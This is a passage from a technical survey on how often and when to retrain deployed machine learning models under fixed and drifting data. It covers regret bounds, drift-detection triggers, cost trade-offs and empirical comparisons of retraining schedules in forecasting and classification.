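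Choosing when to update lowers the best achievable total by a logarithmic factor. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proves that the best total for N arms is of order N^(1/3) · T^(2/3)/log^(2/3)(2 + T/N), as long as this is below T. Playing one arm throughout each block gives a bound without the denominator. Gan's learner switches between two arms at a random moment within a block, then compares their average losses over the 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds immediately before and after the switch. This gives most weight to the results closest to the switch, where the common movement has had the least time to change the losses. For four arms and 3,650 rounds, the denominator is about 3.6, but the unknown constants could outweigh it at that horizon.

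### Retraining when losses rise

The lazy algorithms use the losses of every alternative, but the operators of a deployed predictor usually see only the current model's losses. Sima and colleagues study rules that use only those losses, and not the model's internals, to decide when to retrain. Their two algorithms handle an unknown learning curve and sudden changes in the data.

The first applies when loss falls like n^(−α) with an unknown α below 1. The learner starts with a guess for α close to 1, so it first retrains early, after about ln T rounds, or 8 in the ten-year system. At each planned retraining, it compares the average loss since the last one with the loss expected under its guess. If the loss is too high, it lowers the guess and uses the new value to space later retrainings. It achieves the fully online rate, up to logarithmic factors, with about log log T retrainings.

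The second adds up the model's losses since its last update. If the total is much higher than the learning curve and chance would account for, the learner treats the source as changed. It discards the older data, collects new examples and restarts its retraining schedule. A change that raises the loss only slightly may go undetected, but it also adds few mistakes before the next retraining.

With nine retrainings and one sudden change in ten years, the algorithm is guaranteed to make at most about 45 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that retrains on a fixed schedule could make 365 mistakes if the change came just after an update and made its model wrong on every prediction until the next one. The algorithm needs to know how many changes to expect, and it assumes that some rule in its class is always correct between changes. If no rule is always correct, high losses may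 only mean that the problem is hard, and in that case retraining wouldn't reduce them.

Sima and colleagues prove that no loss-driven rule for timing two retrainings can do well in every environment. They construct two classes of rules from which a model might come. If a learner doesn't know which class it has, its expected total loss in at least one case will be larger than the best possible by a factor that grows as a power of T.

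The best time for the first retraining depends on the learning curve. On a 1/n curve, the best plan with two retrainings makes the first after about 15 days and leads to 44 mistakes in ten years. On a 1/√n curve, the formula for power-law curves gives about 108 days for the first retraining. Until it retrains, the learner sees only the mistakes of an untrained model, which don't show how fast a trained one would improve. If it waits 108 days and the curve is 1/n, it makes 108 mistakes before the first retraining, more than twice the best plan's total for the decade. If it retrains after 15 days and the curve is 1/√n, it has only one retraining left for the rest of the decade. Allowing more retrainings removes this difficulty for a fixed source, because the doubling schedule works for any learning curve that never rises.

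### Retraining when waiting costs more

A loss-driven rule can show that a model is doing badly, but it doesn't account for whether the benefit of retraining exceeds its cost. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) proposes comparing the two. He calls the gap between a frozen model and a continuously updated one "learning debt". Operators can estimate it with a "shadow model", which is simpler than the deployed model and refit often on recent data. If the shadow model predicts much better than the deployed one, retraining should help. If both predict badly, the cause may be faulty labels or missing features.

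Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, formalizes this as a rule to retrain when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. The debt alone is a poor trigger because the shadow model keeps learning while the deployed one doesn't, so the debt grows even when nothing has changed. Katz therefore subtracts the average debt of a model of the same age in a stable environment.

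Katz's article gives rough costs of $1,000 for a retraining and $500 for each day with a stale model. If monitoring puts the probability of a shift at 30% and the next scheduled retraining is 20 days away, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 × $500 = $3,000. This is more than the $1,000 cost of retraining, so the operators should retrain now. The same is true at any probability above 10%, which is the cost of retraining divided by the $10,000 that a stale model would cost over the 20 days.

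The formal paper's threshold for the same choice is $1,000/($1,000 + $10,000), or about 9%. This is lower because the paper counts the cost of retraining only when it turns out to be unnecessary. That makes sense if a shifted model will have to be retrained eventually anyway.

The rule is sensitive to the length of a period. If the operators look only one day ahead, waiting costs at most $500, which is less than the $1,000 cost of retraining, so they would never retrain, even if they were certain that the model was stale. Katz acknowledges that the rule covers only one period and that a full solution would include the value of later choices. A simple remedy is to add up the losses from staleness and retrain when they reach $1,000, which takes two days here. For a single shift, this costs at most twice as much as the best decision in hindsight, because waiting was right if the shift reverses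 within two days, and if it lasts, the operators pay $2,000 instead of the $1,000 for retraining at once.

All these triggers need a signal that arrives quickly. In one of Katz's examples, a travel company's model assumes that customers make 60% of bookings at least 30 days before arrival. Customers start to book later, and the share falls to 40%. The company would have to wait until the arrival dates to see its forecasts fail, but it can see the change in booking times at once.

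### Review dates when each review is expensive

Sometimes the only way to find out whether a new model is better is to train it. This is the case in *The Challenger*, where a company may replace its current model with one that uses a new data source. At each review, the company trains the new model on all the data collected so far. Waiting improves the new model but leaves less time to benefit from it.

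Suppose, as before, that the cost of a training run grows as a power of the amount of data, and that t is the best day to switch. On a geometric schedule, all the reviews up to day t together cost as much as a single run on day t, up to a constant factor. If the reviews are Λ days apart, they cost more by a factor of order t/Λ. If instead every run costs the same, the geometric schedule needs about log t runs and the equally spaced one needs t/Λ.

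The geometric schedule may have no review close to the best day, but the loss from this is small. For instance, if the new model's daily advantage after t days is 1 − 1/√t, with one example a day and 3,650 days in all, the best day to switch is about day 154. A company with weekly reviews can switch on that day, after 22 training runs on a total of 1,771 examples. If it instead doubles the interval after each review, its closest review is on day 128, after eight runs on a total of 255 examples. Switching on day 128 reduces the total benefit by only about 0.1%, because the advantage is growing slowly by then.

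The calculation assumes that the source of the data doesn't change. If it changes on day 129, a company on the doubling schedule won't review its model again until day 256.

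## How much does a stale model cost when the world is changing?

When the source of the data changes, a frozen model gets worse with age. Long gaps between updates then raise the loss throughout a system's life, not mainly in its first year. If the extra loss is proportional to the model's age, retraining twice as often halves it. The best interval between updates balances this reduction in loss against the cost of retraining. Even a learner that updates every day lags behind a drifting source, because it learns from data that are already slightly out of date.

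### Regret against a moving target

So far, regret has compared the learner with the best single fixed rule in hindsight, but that rule can be a poor one when the world changes. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example that amounts to the guessing game with a hidden number that is 0 for the first half of the rounds and 1 for the second half. Over ten years, the best fixed guess is 0.5, with a total loss of 912.5. A learner that guesses 0.5 every day therefore has zero regret, even though each guess is off by 0.5.

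Suppose instead that the learner starts at 0 and copies the latest number it has seen at each update. With yearly updates, it updates just before the number changes, so it guesses 0 for the whole sixth year and loses 365. Its regret is 365 − 912.5 = −547.5, which looks excellent even though the learner made the largest possible error every day that year. With daily updates, it would lose only 1.

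Dynamic regret avoids this problem by comparing the learner with the best decision in each round:

Dynamic regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σₜ minᵤ ℓₜ(u).

In the example, it is 912.5 for the constant guess, 365 for yearly updates and 1 for daily updates.

Measured regret also depends on what the learner is compared with. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports a test with five models whose quality changed suddenly, gradually or in a repeating cycle. The learner adjusted the weight it gave to each model, and the test measured its regret against the best fixed weighting. Regret was lowest under the repeating cycle, because the changes in quality averaged out and a fixed weighting did well. If the comparison were instead a weighting that changed with the cycle, the learner could find it hard to keep up.

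### When a model ages steadily

Change can be gradual, as when customers' tastes shift, or abrupt, as when a new tax takes effect. For gradual drift, suppose that each day since training adds γ to the daily loss of the deployed model, compared with a model retrained on data up to the present. This extra loss is the model's staleness. With b days between retrainings, the model is about b/2 days old on average, so its average staleness is about γb/2 a day. If each retraining costs c, in the same units as the loss, the total daily cost is

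γb/2 + c/b.

Setting the derivative, γ/2 − c/b², to zero gives the best interval,

b = √(2c/γ),

and a daily cost of √(2cγ), half of it from staleness and half from retraining. (Inventory planners use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time.)

For example, suppose c = 10 and γ = 0.001. This is fast drift. If loss is the probability of a mistake, a model that goes a year without retraining makes about 36 more mistakes per hundred decisions than it did at the start. The best retraining interval is 141 days, which costs 0.141 a day, or 516 over ten years. Yearly retraining costs 0.210 a day, or 766 over ten years. Daily retraining costs over 10 a day, almost all of it for retraining.

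An interval twice or half the best length raises the cost by only 25%. Since the best interval depends on the square root of the drift rate γ, the operators could misjudge γ by a factor of four and the cost would still rise by no more than 25%. Yearly retraining would be the best choice if γ were about 0.00015, which means 5.5 more mistakes per hundred after a year, or if each retraining cost 67.

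Each additional update reduces the loss by less than the one before. With m evenly spaced updates a year and γ = 0.001, staleness adds about 66.6/m to the year's loss, so going from m updates to m + 1 cuts that by 66.6/(m(m + 1)).

| Updates a year | Loss from staleness a year | Saved by the last update added | Total cost a year with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | – | 76.6 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
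| 3 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 56.7 |
| 12 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 125.6 |
| 52 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 521.3 |

A third update each year saves 11.1 mistakes and costs the equivalent of 10, so it is barely worth making, and a fourth is not. Twelve updates a year remove eleven twelfths of the staleness of a yearly schedule. Updating more often than that can save at most another 5.6 mistakes a year.

More traffic justifies more frequent updates. At a thousand decisions a day, each day the model ages adds one mistake a day, compared with a thousandth of a mistake at one decision a day, and the best interval between updates falls to 4.5 days. This interval doesn't depend on how long the system stays in use, whereas the best interval against an adversary grew with that time.

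It is reasonable to assume that staleness grows linearly if the right answer drifts at random. In Katz's simulation of gradual drift, the slope that the model has to learn takes an independent random step each period. Under squared error, the expected staleness is then proportional to the model's age, because the variances of independent steps add up. Katz's steps have a standard deviation of 0.15, so expected staleness grows by 0.0225 per period.

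If the slope moves steadily in one direction instead, staleness grows with the square of the model's age, so its average over each interval is a third of its final value rather than half. If staleness reaches the same 0.365 after a year, the best interval for c = 10 is 176 days, somewhat longer than before, because staleness grows slowly at first.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes a method by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis that doesn't assume any particular curve. The method uses a table that gives the cost, relative to a fresh model, of using the model from each date on the data of each later date. A schedule's cost is the sum of the entries for the models it uses, plus a fixed cost for each retraining.

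### When the world changes all at once

When an abrupt change comes on a random day, the next retraining is half an interval away on average. If the change raises the daily loss by h until then, it adds hb/2 to the total loss on average and hb at worst. With λ such changes a day on average, the expected added loss is about λhb/2 a day, the same as for gradual drift with γ = λh. One change every 500 days that raises the daily loss by 0.5 therefore gives γ = 0.001 again, and a best interval of 141 days.

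However, the outcomes vary far more. With yearly updates, one such change can cause anywhere from almost no extra mistakes to 182, depending on its date. On the 141-day schedule, the operators retrain three or four times for every change, mostly unnecessarily, so the triggers described in the last section are most useful here. The straight-line formula also overstates the extra loss when a second change arrives before the model has recovered from the first. If the extra loss can never exceed 0.5, the expected extra loss from yearly updating is about 0.145 a day, rather than the 0.183 the formula gives.

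A sudden shift in the distribution of examples can cause mistakes even if the correct answers stay the same. *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (Aberlé, Quinn and Saday, 2026) studies this setting, where one fixed rule labels every example but the distribution can change without warning. For instance, the rule might be to label an example "yes" if it is at or above a cutoff between 0 and 1. Each January, an adversary picks the midpoint of the range in which the cutoff could still lie and places all of that year's examples there.

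A learner that updates daily has a 50% chance of being wrong on 1 January and is right for the rest of the year, so it makes an average of five mistakes in ten years. A learner that updates yearly has a 50% chance of being wrong all year, so it makes an average of 1,825 mistakes over the same ten years.

Aberlé and colleagues define an "epoch dimension", the number of such questions an adversary can ask using at most n distributions. In the worst case, the best learner that updates every round makes an expected number of mistakes proportional to this dimension, up to a factor of log T. For linear classifiers with ten inputs, it is 10n + 1, so each new distribution can cause about ten more mistakes. If there are only ten possible cases and any labelling of them is allowed, the dimension stays at ten however often the distribution shifts, because the learner never has to learn the same case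 twice.

### How much old data to use

At each update, the learner also has to decide how far back its training data should go. As *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) explains, using more examples reduces the effect of chance on the model, but the older examples come from a distribution that has since changed.

The theory measures drift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let γ now be the maximum distance between the distributions in consecutive rounds. A frozen model's error rate can then rise by at most γ per round, so the straight line from the simple model is the worst case for a model that starts without errors. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way.

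If the learner trains on the latest r examples and the labels are noisy, chance contributes error of order √(d/r) and drift contributes error of order rγ. Their sum is smallest when r is about (d/γ²)^(1/3), which gives an error of order (dγ)^(1/3). If some rule in the class labels every example in a given round correctly, the error from chance falls faster, roughly as d/r. The best r is then about √(d/γ), which gives an error of about √(dγ).

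For d = 1 and γ = 0.001, ignoring constants, the learner should use the last 100 days of data if the data is noisy, and its extra error will be about 0.1. Without noise, it should use the last 32 days, and its error will be about 0.03. Even with daily updates, this adds up over ten years to about 365 extra mistakes with noise, or about 115 mistakes without it.

Bartlett (1992) proved early bounds of this kind in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*. The upper bound on the error first falls as d/t, as it would with a fixed source, then levels off at a value that depends on the drift. According to Sima and colleagues' summary of these results, the best total loss with updates in every round lies between orders Tγ^(1/2) and Tγ^(1/3).

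They describe the gap between the two as open, but later work cited in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) settles it for a fixed d. The exponent is ½ when the labels are noiseless and ⅓ when the noise can be arbitrary. Ma, Cao and colleagues also show that ½ is achievable if each label is flipped at random with a probability safely below one half, but their method can be extremely slow. For linear classifiers, they give a fast algorithm with an exponent of ⅓ and formal evidence that no fast algorithm can do better under this kind of noise.

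These rates also show how much drift a learner can tolerate. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proves that a learner with noisy labels can keep its extra error below ε only if the drift rate is at most about ε³/d. Halving ε therefore requires drift to be about eight times slower.

Either the cases or the correct answers can drift, and the cutoff example shows drift in the cases. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) gives an algorithm that handles both kinds at once. Its error is within a logarithmic factor of the best any learner could achieve, even a learner that faces only one kind of drift.

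### How many updates the best rate requires

None of these rates requires an update in every round. Ma and colleagues analyse a learner that retrains about every √(d/γ) rounds, using only the data since its last retraining. Right after retraining, its extra error is of order √(dγ). Drift can add at most about √(d/γ) × γ = √(dγ) before the next retraining, so waiting for a full window of new data raises the error by only a constant factor. With one round per day, d = 1 and γ = 0.001, the learner retrains about every 32 days, or 115 times in ten years.

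Sima and colleagues apply their algorithm for sudden changes to gradual drift by dividing the drift into short stretches in which the source barely moves. Up to logarithms, they achieve a total loss of order Tγ^(1/3) with about Tγ^(1/3) updates, and both figures are 365 in the example. Without noise, the schedule of Ma and colleagues has a lower loss with fewer updates, but it requires knowing γ. Sima and colleagues state their theorem for an unknown γ, but their proof uses γ to choose the algorithm's setting for the number of changes, so in practice anyone using the algorithm would have to estimate γ.

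A yearly schedule falls well short of these rates. Its average staleness can be as high as 0.18, about six times the 0.03 that is unavoidable even with daily retraining. Retraining every 30 days would reduce the staleness to 0.015.

At a thousand examples a day, the source changes a thousandth as much between consecutive examples, and the unavoidable error falls to about 0.001. The yearly model's staleness stays at 0.18 because it depends on how many days have passed. More traffic therefore increases the advantage of updating often when the source drifts, whereas it made yearly retraining almost harmless when the source was fixed.

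### A limit on the total change

Besbes and colleagues limit the total change over all rounds instead of the change in each round. Their variation budget, V, caps the sum of the changes in the loss function from one round to the next, where each change is measured at the decision where the loss differs most. The learner's opponent can use the budget for a few large shifts or many small ones. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) defines a similar budget for nonconvex losses, based on changes in the gradient.

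Their learner restarts gradient descent every w rounds and forgets what it learned before. On the unit ball with gradients no longer than 1, its regret against the best fixed decision for a block of w rounds is at most √w, which adds up to T/√w over all blocks. The best fixed decision for the block may itself be worse than the best decision in each round. But if the losses change by Vⱼ in total during block j, a decision that is best in one of its rounds is within 2Vⱼ of the best in every other. This adds at most 2wVⱼ per block, so

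Dynamic regret ≤ T/√w + 2wV.

A longer block gives gradient descent more time to learn, but outdated losses also influence it for longer. The bound is smallest at w = (T/(4V))^(2/3), where it is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this order if its gradients are noisy. For strongly convex losses, the best order is √(VT). If V grows in proportion to T, so does every learner's dynamic regret.

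When a learner updates only every b rounds, Qiao and Wu's bound has √(bw) in place of √w. The best block is then b^(1/3) times longer and the regret bound b^(1/3) times higher, provided that a block contains at least one batch. With V = 1 over ten years, the bound is 564 for daily updates, 1,754 for updates every 30 days and 4,034 for yearly updates. The yearly bound is uninformative, because even a learner that never leaves the centre of the ball has a dynamic regret of at most 3,650.

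Besbes and colleagues also show that gradient descent can achieve the optimal order of regret without restarts if its step size is proportional to (V/T)^(1/3). With V = 1, this step is about four times as long as the one used to compete with a fixed decision, and it should be longer still if there is more change. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* recommends the opposite, a low learning rate, when the pattern of drift is unknown. That advice is based on comparisons with a fixed weighting, and following it could make a learner adapt too slowly to a lasting change.

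The same order applies when the learner has to experiment. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves that dynamic regret in linear bandits is at least of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), times a factor that depends on the number of features. In the hard case, each block begins a new problem, and the differences are too small for the learner to detect reliably before the block ends.

With few batches, a single change can cause high regret. Esfandiari and colleagues note that if the arms' average rewards may change even once, a learner with M batches over T rounds has regret of at least order T/M, because one batch must contain at least T/M rounds and the change can come at its start. Ten batches over ten years of daily rounds therefore give regret of at least order 365, however the learner spaces them. When average rewards were fixed, five well-timed batches were almost as good as updating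 every round.

### Choosing a window without knowing the drift rate

The best window depends on how fast the world is changing, which operators rarely know, and a wrong guess can greatly increase regret. In one of Besbes and colleagues' examples, the learner prepares for a constant amount of change, but the true amount grows as T^(1/4). Its regret is then of order T^(11/12) instead of T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 1,840 instead of 470 for T = 3,650 rounds.

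Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose the window without estimating the drift. The learner compares estimates from the latest r examples with estimates from the latest 2r. If the difference could be due to chance, it doubles r and repeats the comparison. If not, it stops and trains on the latest r examples.

Suppose customers accepted 60% of the latest 128 offers but only 45% of the latest 256. Chance typically moves an average of 128 yes-or-no results by about 4 percentage points (the proof uses a wider margin), so the learner has good reason to suspect drift and ignore the older half. If the source were fixed, the learner would usually keep doubling the window until it covered at least half of all the data. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very small logarithmic term.

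*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) extends the approach to estimating the probabilities of outcomes when the set of possible outcomes is unknown or changes over time. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) also treats the choice of window as a statistical test, where the learner pools old and new data unless it detects a harmful shift.

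*On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives an algorithm that achieves the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) regret rate without knowing the variation budget V, a problem Besbes and colleagues had left open.

Another measure of change is the path length, the total distance that the comparison decision moves. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for delayed feedback that adapts to an unknown path length. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether a learner that isn't given the path length must have higher regret when gradient noise is often extreme.

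### Where the straight line fails

The simple formula assumes that a model only gets worse with age, that retraining brings it fully up to date, and that the model's own decisions don't change the world.

The first assumption fails when changes are seasonal. Suppose a quantity follows a yearly sine curve between −1 and 1, and the model always predicts the value at its last update. Retraining once a year, at the peak, gives an average squared error of 1.5. Retraining at both the peak and the trough gives the same error, although the formula implies that a second update would halve it. Twelve updates a year reduce the error to about 0.05.

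Older data works better here. A model that averages a whole year of data has an error of 0.5 on any retraining schedule. If the pattern repeats exactly, a model that looks up the same date in the previous year makes no errors and never needs retraining.

Retraining soon after a sudden break may not bring the model up to date because there is too little new data. Suppose a break makes the old data useless and raises the old model's loss to 0.5 mistakes a day, and a model trained on n days of new data has a loss of 1/√n. If the yearly update happens nine days after the break, the new model has a loss of ⅓ and makes about 122 mistakes before the next update, 365 days later. If the operators postpone the update by 30 days, the old model makes 15 more mistakes, but the new one has a loss of about 0.16, which brings the total over the same 365 days to about 69.

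## What have comparisons of retraining schedules measured?

Measured losses from slow updating vary widely. Retail sales forecasts got less than 5% worse after a year without retraining, while models that predict ad clicks clearly lost accuracy within an hour. Comparisons disagree on whether it is better to retrain on a fixed schedule or when a trigger fires, largely because how well a trigger works depends on its settings.

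### Fixed schedules against triggers

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations of a classifier whose data change partway through. In the synthetic runs, 10,000 examples arrive one at a time. A linear classifier predicts a yes-or-no label for each and receives the correct label immediately afterwards. After example 5,000, the labelling rule changes all at once, shifts gradually over 1,000 examples, or switches back and forth every 1,000 examples.

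Each run allows 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. A new model takes effect only after a delay (11 to 520 examples in the main runs), and no other retraining can start during the delay.

Dasari compares three ways of using this budget. The periodic policy spaces the retrainings evenly. The error-threshold policy retrains when the error rate over the last 200 examples exceeds 27%. The third policy retrains when ADWIN, a statistical test, finds that recent errors differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain. The table gives average accuracy after example 5,000 for a model that is not updated between retrainings.

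| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

For a lasting change, the periodic policy beat both triggers by 9 to 16 percentage points. When the rule kept switching back and forth, the error threshold beat the periodic policy by about 4 points, but that difference could be due to chance.

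The error-threshold policy did badly because it retrained too early. With the shortest delay, it used its whole budget before the change and could not retrain afterwards. A longer delay helped by limiting how fast the policy could use up its retrainings. Lengthening the delay to 520 examples raised accuracy after a sudden change from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the periodic policy's average.

The 27% threshold seems to have been too low. The normal error rate in Dasari's baseline runs was 23.8%, and an average of 200 yes-or-no results typically varies by about 3 percentage points, so chance alone will often push it above 27%. A threshold of 35% would be almost four standard deviations above normal. The average would still cross it within about 80 examples of a sudden change, because the frozen model is then wrong about half the time.

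Dasari tried thresholds up to 35% when calibrating the policy, but preferred settings that detected the change quickly. The chosen setting was also unreliable. With two random seeds, the policy used all five retrainings before the change, and with a third, it used all five afterward.

ADWIN, by contrast, used only 30% of its budget under gradual change, because errors rose too slowly for older and newer results to differ clearly.

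The design also favours the periodic policy somewhat. The change always comes halfway through the stream, so an evenly spaced schedule always has about half its budget left when the change comes. The periodic policy still loses retrainings when deployment is slow. With a budget of 20, a retraining is due every 500 examples. If each retraining takes 520 examples to deploy, the next is due before the last has finished, and the system skips every second one.

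### Learning from every example

In the other half of the runs, the deployed model also takes a small gradient step after every example. The choice of retraining policy then hardly matters. None of 54 comparisons between policies met Dasari's criteria for practical importance, which include a gap of at least 2 percentage points.

| Data | Frozen model, periodic retraining | Update after every example, no full retraining |
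|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Network intrusions (LUFlow) | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Loan defaults (LendingClub) | 70.4% | 71.5% |

On the synthetic data, much of the gap comes from the wait for the next update. If the periodic schedule retrains at multiples of its interval, it first retrains on new data 1,000 examples after a sudden change when the budget is 5 or 10, and 500 examples after it when the budget is 20. Until then, the old model is right about half the time. This lowers average accuracy over the last 5,000 examples by nearly 5 points, out of a total gap of about 7. The rest may come from training on a small sample of recent data.

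Small samples also explain why periodic full retraining lowered the accuracy of the loan model that was already learning from every example, from 71.5% to 70.2%. Each retraining replaced a model trained on the whole stream with one fitted only to recent loans.

These results are for a linear model that gets every label immediately. A large neural network may respond differently to a stream of single-example updates. Labels also often arrive late. For example, a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

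More frequent updates don't always reduce mistakes, even at the start of learning. Arnold (2025), in *Guess-and-Learn (G&L)*, counted the mistakes that models make while labelling a dataset, starting with no labelled examples. A small neural network labelling MNIST digits made the fewest mistakes when it updated every 10 images, but it made fewer when it updated every 200 images than every 50.

Arnold suggests that the cause is unstable training. The order of the images is another possible cause. The network always chose the image it was least certain about to label next, so each update changed which images it saw. In a related test, this kind of selection caused more early mistakes than choosing images at random. A network updated every 50 images may have moved on to harder images before it was good enough to label them. This result doesn't contradict earlier sections, which assumed that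 the update schedule doesn't affect the order of the data.

### A year without retraining in retail

In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten models that forecast retail sales. Each was a global model, meaning a single model trained on many products' sales histories at once. One dataset had daily sales for 28,298 combinations of product and Walmart store, and the other had weekly sales of 15,053 products, mostly from online sellers. Over a test year, the retraining interval ranged from one week to the whole year.

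Even a year without retraining raised the error of single-number forecasts by less than 5%. On the weekly data, retraining less often slightly improved the forecasts. Forecasts of the range in which sales would fall were more sensitive to the retraining interval. On the Walmart data, their error grew steadily as the interval lengthened, by up to 5 or 6%. However, Zanotti found no statistically significant loss from retraining every month or two instead of weekly.

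Retraining monthly instead of weekly often reduced computing time by 75%, and never retraining reduced it by 90%. Zanotti estimates that forecasting from daily data would cost a retailer the size of Walmart about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none. These figures don't include the cost of forecast errors, which can leave stock unsold or shelves empty.

Zanotti also looked for the best retraining interval for each product. For single-number forecasts, it was typically three to four weeks on the Walmart data and eight to ten weeks on the other dataset, and for range forecasts it was about half as long. Which of ten intervals looks best in hindsight depends partly on luck, so these figures are weak evidence that a particular product needs a particular schedule.

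A loss of under 5% is about what the theory predicts for a fixed source. Every Walmart series had at least two years of data before the test year, so the test year added at most half as much data again. On a 1/√n learning curve, a model frozen after two years of data has about 11% more avoidable loss over the next year than one updated continuously. Much of the error in forecasting one product's daily sales is unavoidable, so total error would increase by a smaller percentage. Zanotti also attributes the result to stable demand.

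However, a frozen forecasting model still receives new data. Several of Zanotti's models take recent sales and their averages as inputs, so if customers start buying twice as much of a product, the forecast can rise without retraining. Retraining matters only if the relationship between recent and future sales changes. A loan-screening model usually has no input that shows how recent borrowers are doing, so its predictions stay the same when repayment rates fall. Results from forecasting therefore apply best to systems that use recent outcomes as inputs to each decision.

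A later study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), reports that retraining models less often doesn't make successive forecasts less consistent and may make them more consistent.

### When each retraining has a price

*When to retrain a machine learning model* scores a schedule by summing the model's error rate in each period and adding a fixed penalty for each retraining. A penalty of 0.1 means one retraining counts as much as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong.

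The method proposed there, UPF, records how accurate each past model was on later data. It fits a simple regression to these records to predict how the current model and a newly trained one would perform. It then retrains if doing so would lower a cautious estimate of total cost, which the true cost should exceed only 5% of the time.

The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall. The first row is the best schedule in hindsight. The fixed-interval rule uses an interval chosen from earlier data with CARA, the cost-table method of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis described in the last section.

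| Rule | Retrainings at price 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings at price 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 69% | 2.54 | 1.0 | 69% | 3.34 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |

ADWIN only tests whether the data have changed, so it retrains as often when retraining is expensive as when it is cheap. When retraining is expensive, this makes it worse than never retraining.

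At the low retraining cost, though, retraining in every period might have beaten UPF. The reported costs imply eight periods, so retraining would cost 0.8 in total. If the models were then 83% accurate, as in the best schedule, errors would add about 1.36, bringing the total to 2.16, compared with 2.24 for UPF. The electricity data change fast enough that, when the retraining cost is low, retraining often matters more than timing it well.

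Averaged over a range of prices, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, two of them synthetic. Its lead over the next-best method was 18% for classifying wildlife photographs and 5% for electricity prices, but under 1% for detecting fake reviews and for predicting which video game critiques become top critiques. The wildlife figure may overstate the benefit of tracking change, because each new model could have a different architecture, so a good rule also lowered its cost by keeping the better models.

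### Forecast errors as a trigger

In *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Kwak, Jung and Park (2027) train a small neural network, PILOT, to decide when to retrain a forecasting model. PILOT uses recent forecast errors to predict whether the average error over the next 48 hours will be higher than over the last 48. It triggers retraining when its output is unusually high, but at most once every 100 hours.

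PILOT was tested with three kinds of forecasting model on eight standard datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. It had the best average rank among seven policies for each kind of model. For one of the models, a neural network called TimesNet, its advantage over periodic retraining was small enough to be due to chance. The table gives the results for TimesNet on ETTm2, a set of readings taken every 15 minutes.

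| Policy | Retrainings | Computing time (seconds) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0 | 0 | 0.198 |
| CARA | 5 | 11 | 0.193 |
| PILOT | 17.7 | 49 | 0.182 |
| ADWIN | 20 | 60 | 0.184 |
| Periodic | 35 | 102 | 0.181 |

PILOT used half the computing time of the periodic policy and had almost the same error. Each retraining took roughly the same time under most policies, so total computing time depended mainly on the number of retrainings.

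Kwak and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the updates' timing from the effect of their number. For a simple linear model, they replaced PILOT's retrainings with the same number at even intervals. Even spacing gave a higher error than PILOT on seven of the eight datasets, and a higher error than no retraining on four. On ETTh1, the error was 0.457 without retraining and 0.562 with evenly spaced retraining.

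This result conflicts with the rest of the study, so it is weaker evidence for well-timed updates than it appears. The periodic policy also retrains at even intervals, yet its error on ETTh1 was only 0.451 with 16 retrainings, about as many as PILOT's 17. It also did better than no retraining on the other three datasets where the evenly spaced version did harm. A small shift in the dates is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so something else about the two tests probably differed.

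Whether a dataset seems to drift can also depend on the model. On the road traffic data, 17 periodic retrainings reduced TimesNet's error by 23%, from 0.600 to 0.463, and the linear model's error by 2%. They didn't improve the third model, iTransformer, whose error without retraining was 0.475. TimesNet probably gained so much because its initial fit was poor and retraining on recent data corrected it.

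Updates can also increase error. On exchange-rate data, PILOT retrained iTransformer about 21 times and raised its error by 20%. Each retraining used only the latest 1,000 readings, which may have been too few for these data.

### Advertising and recommendation

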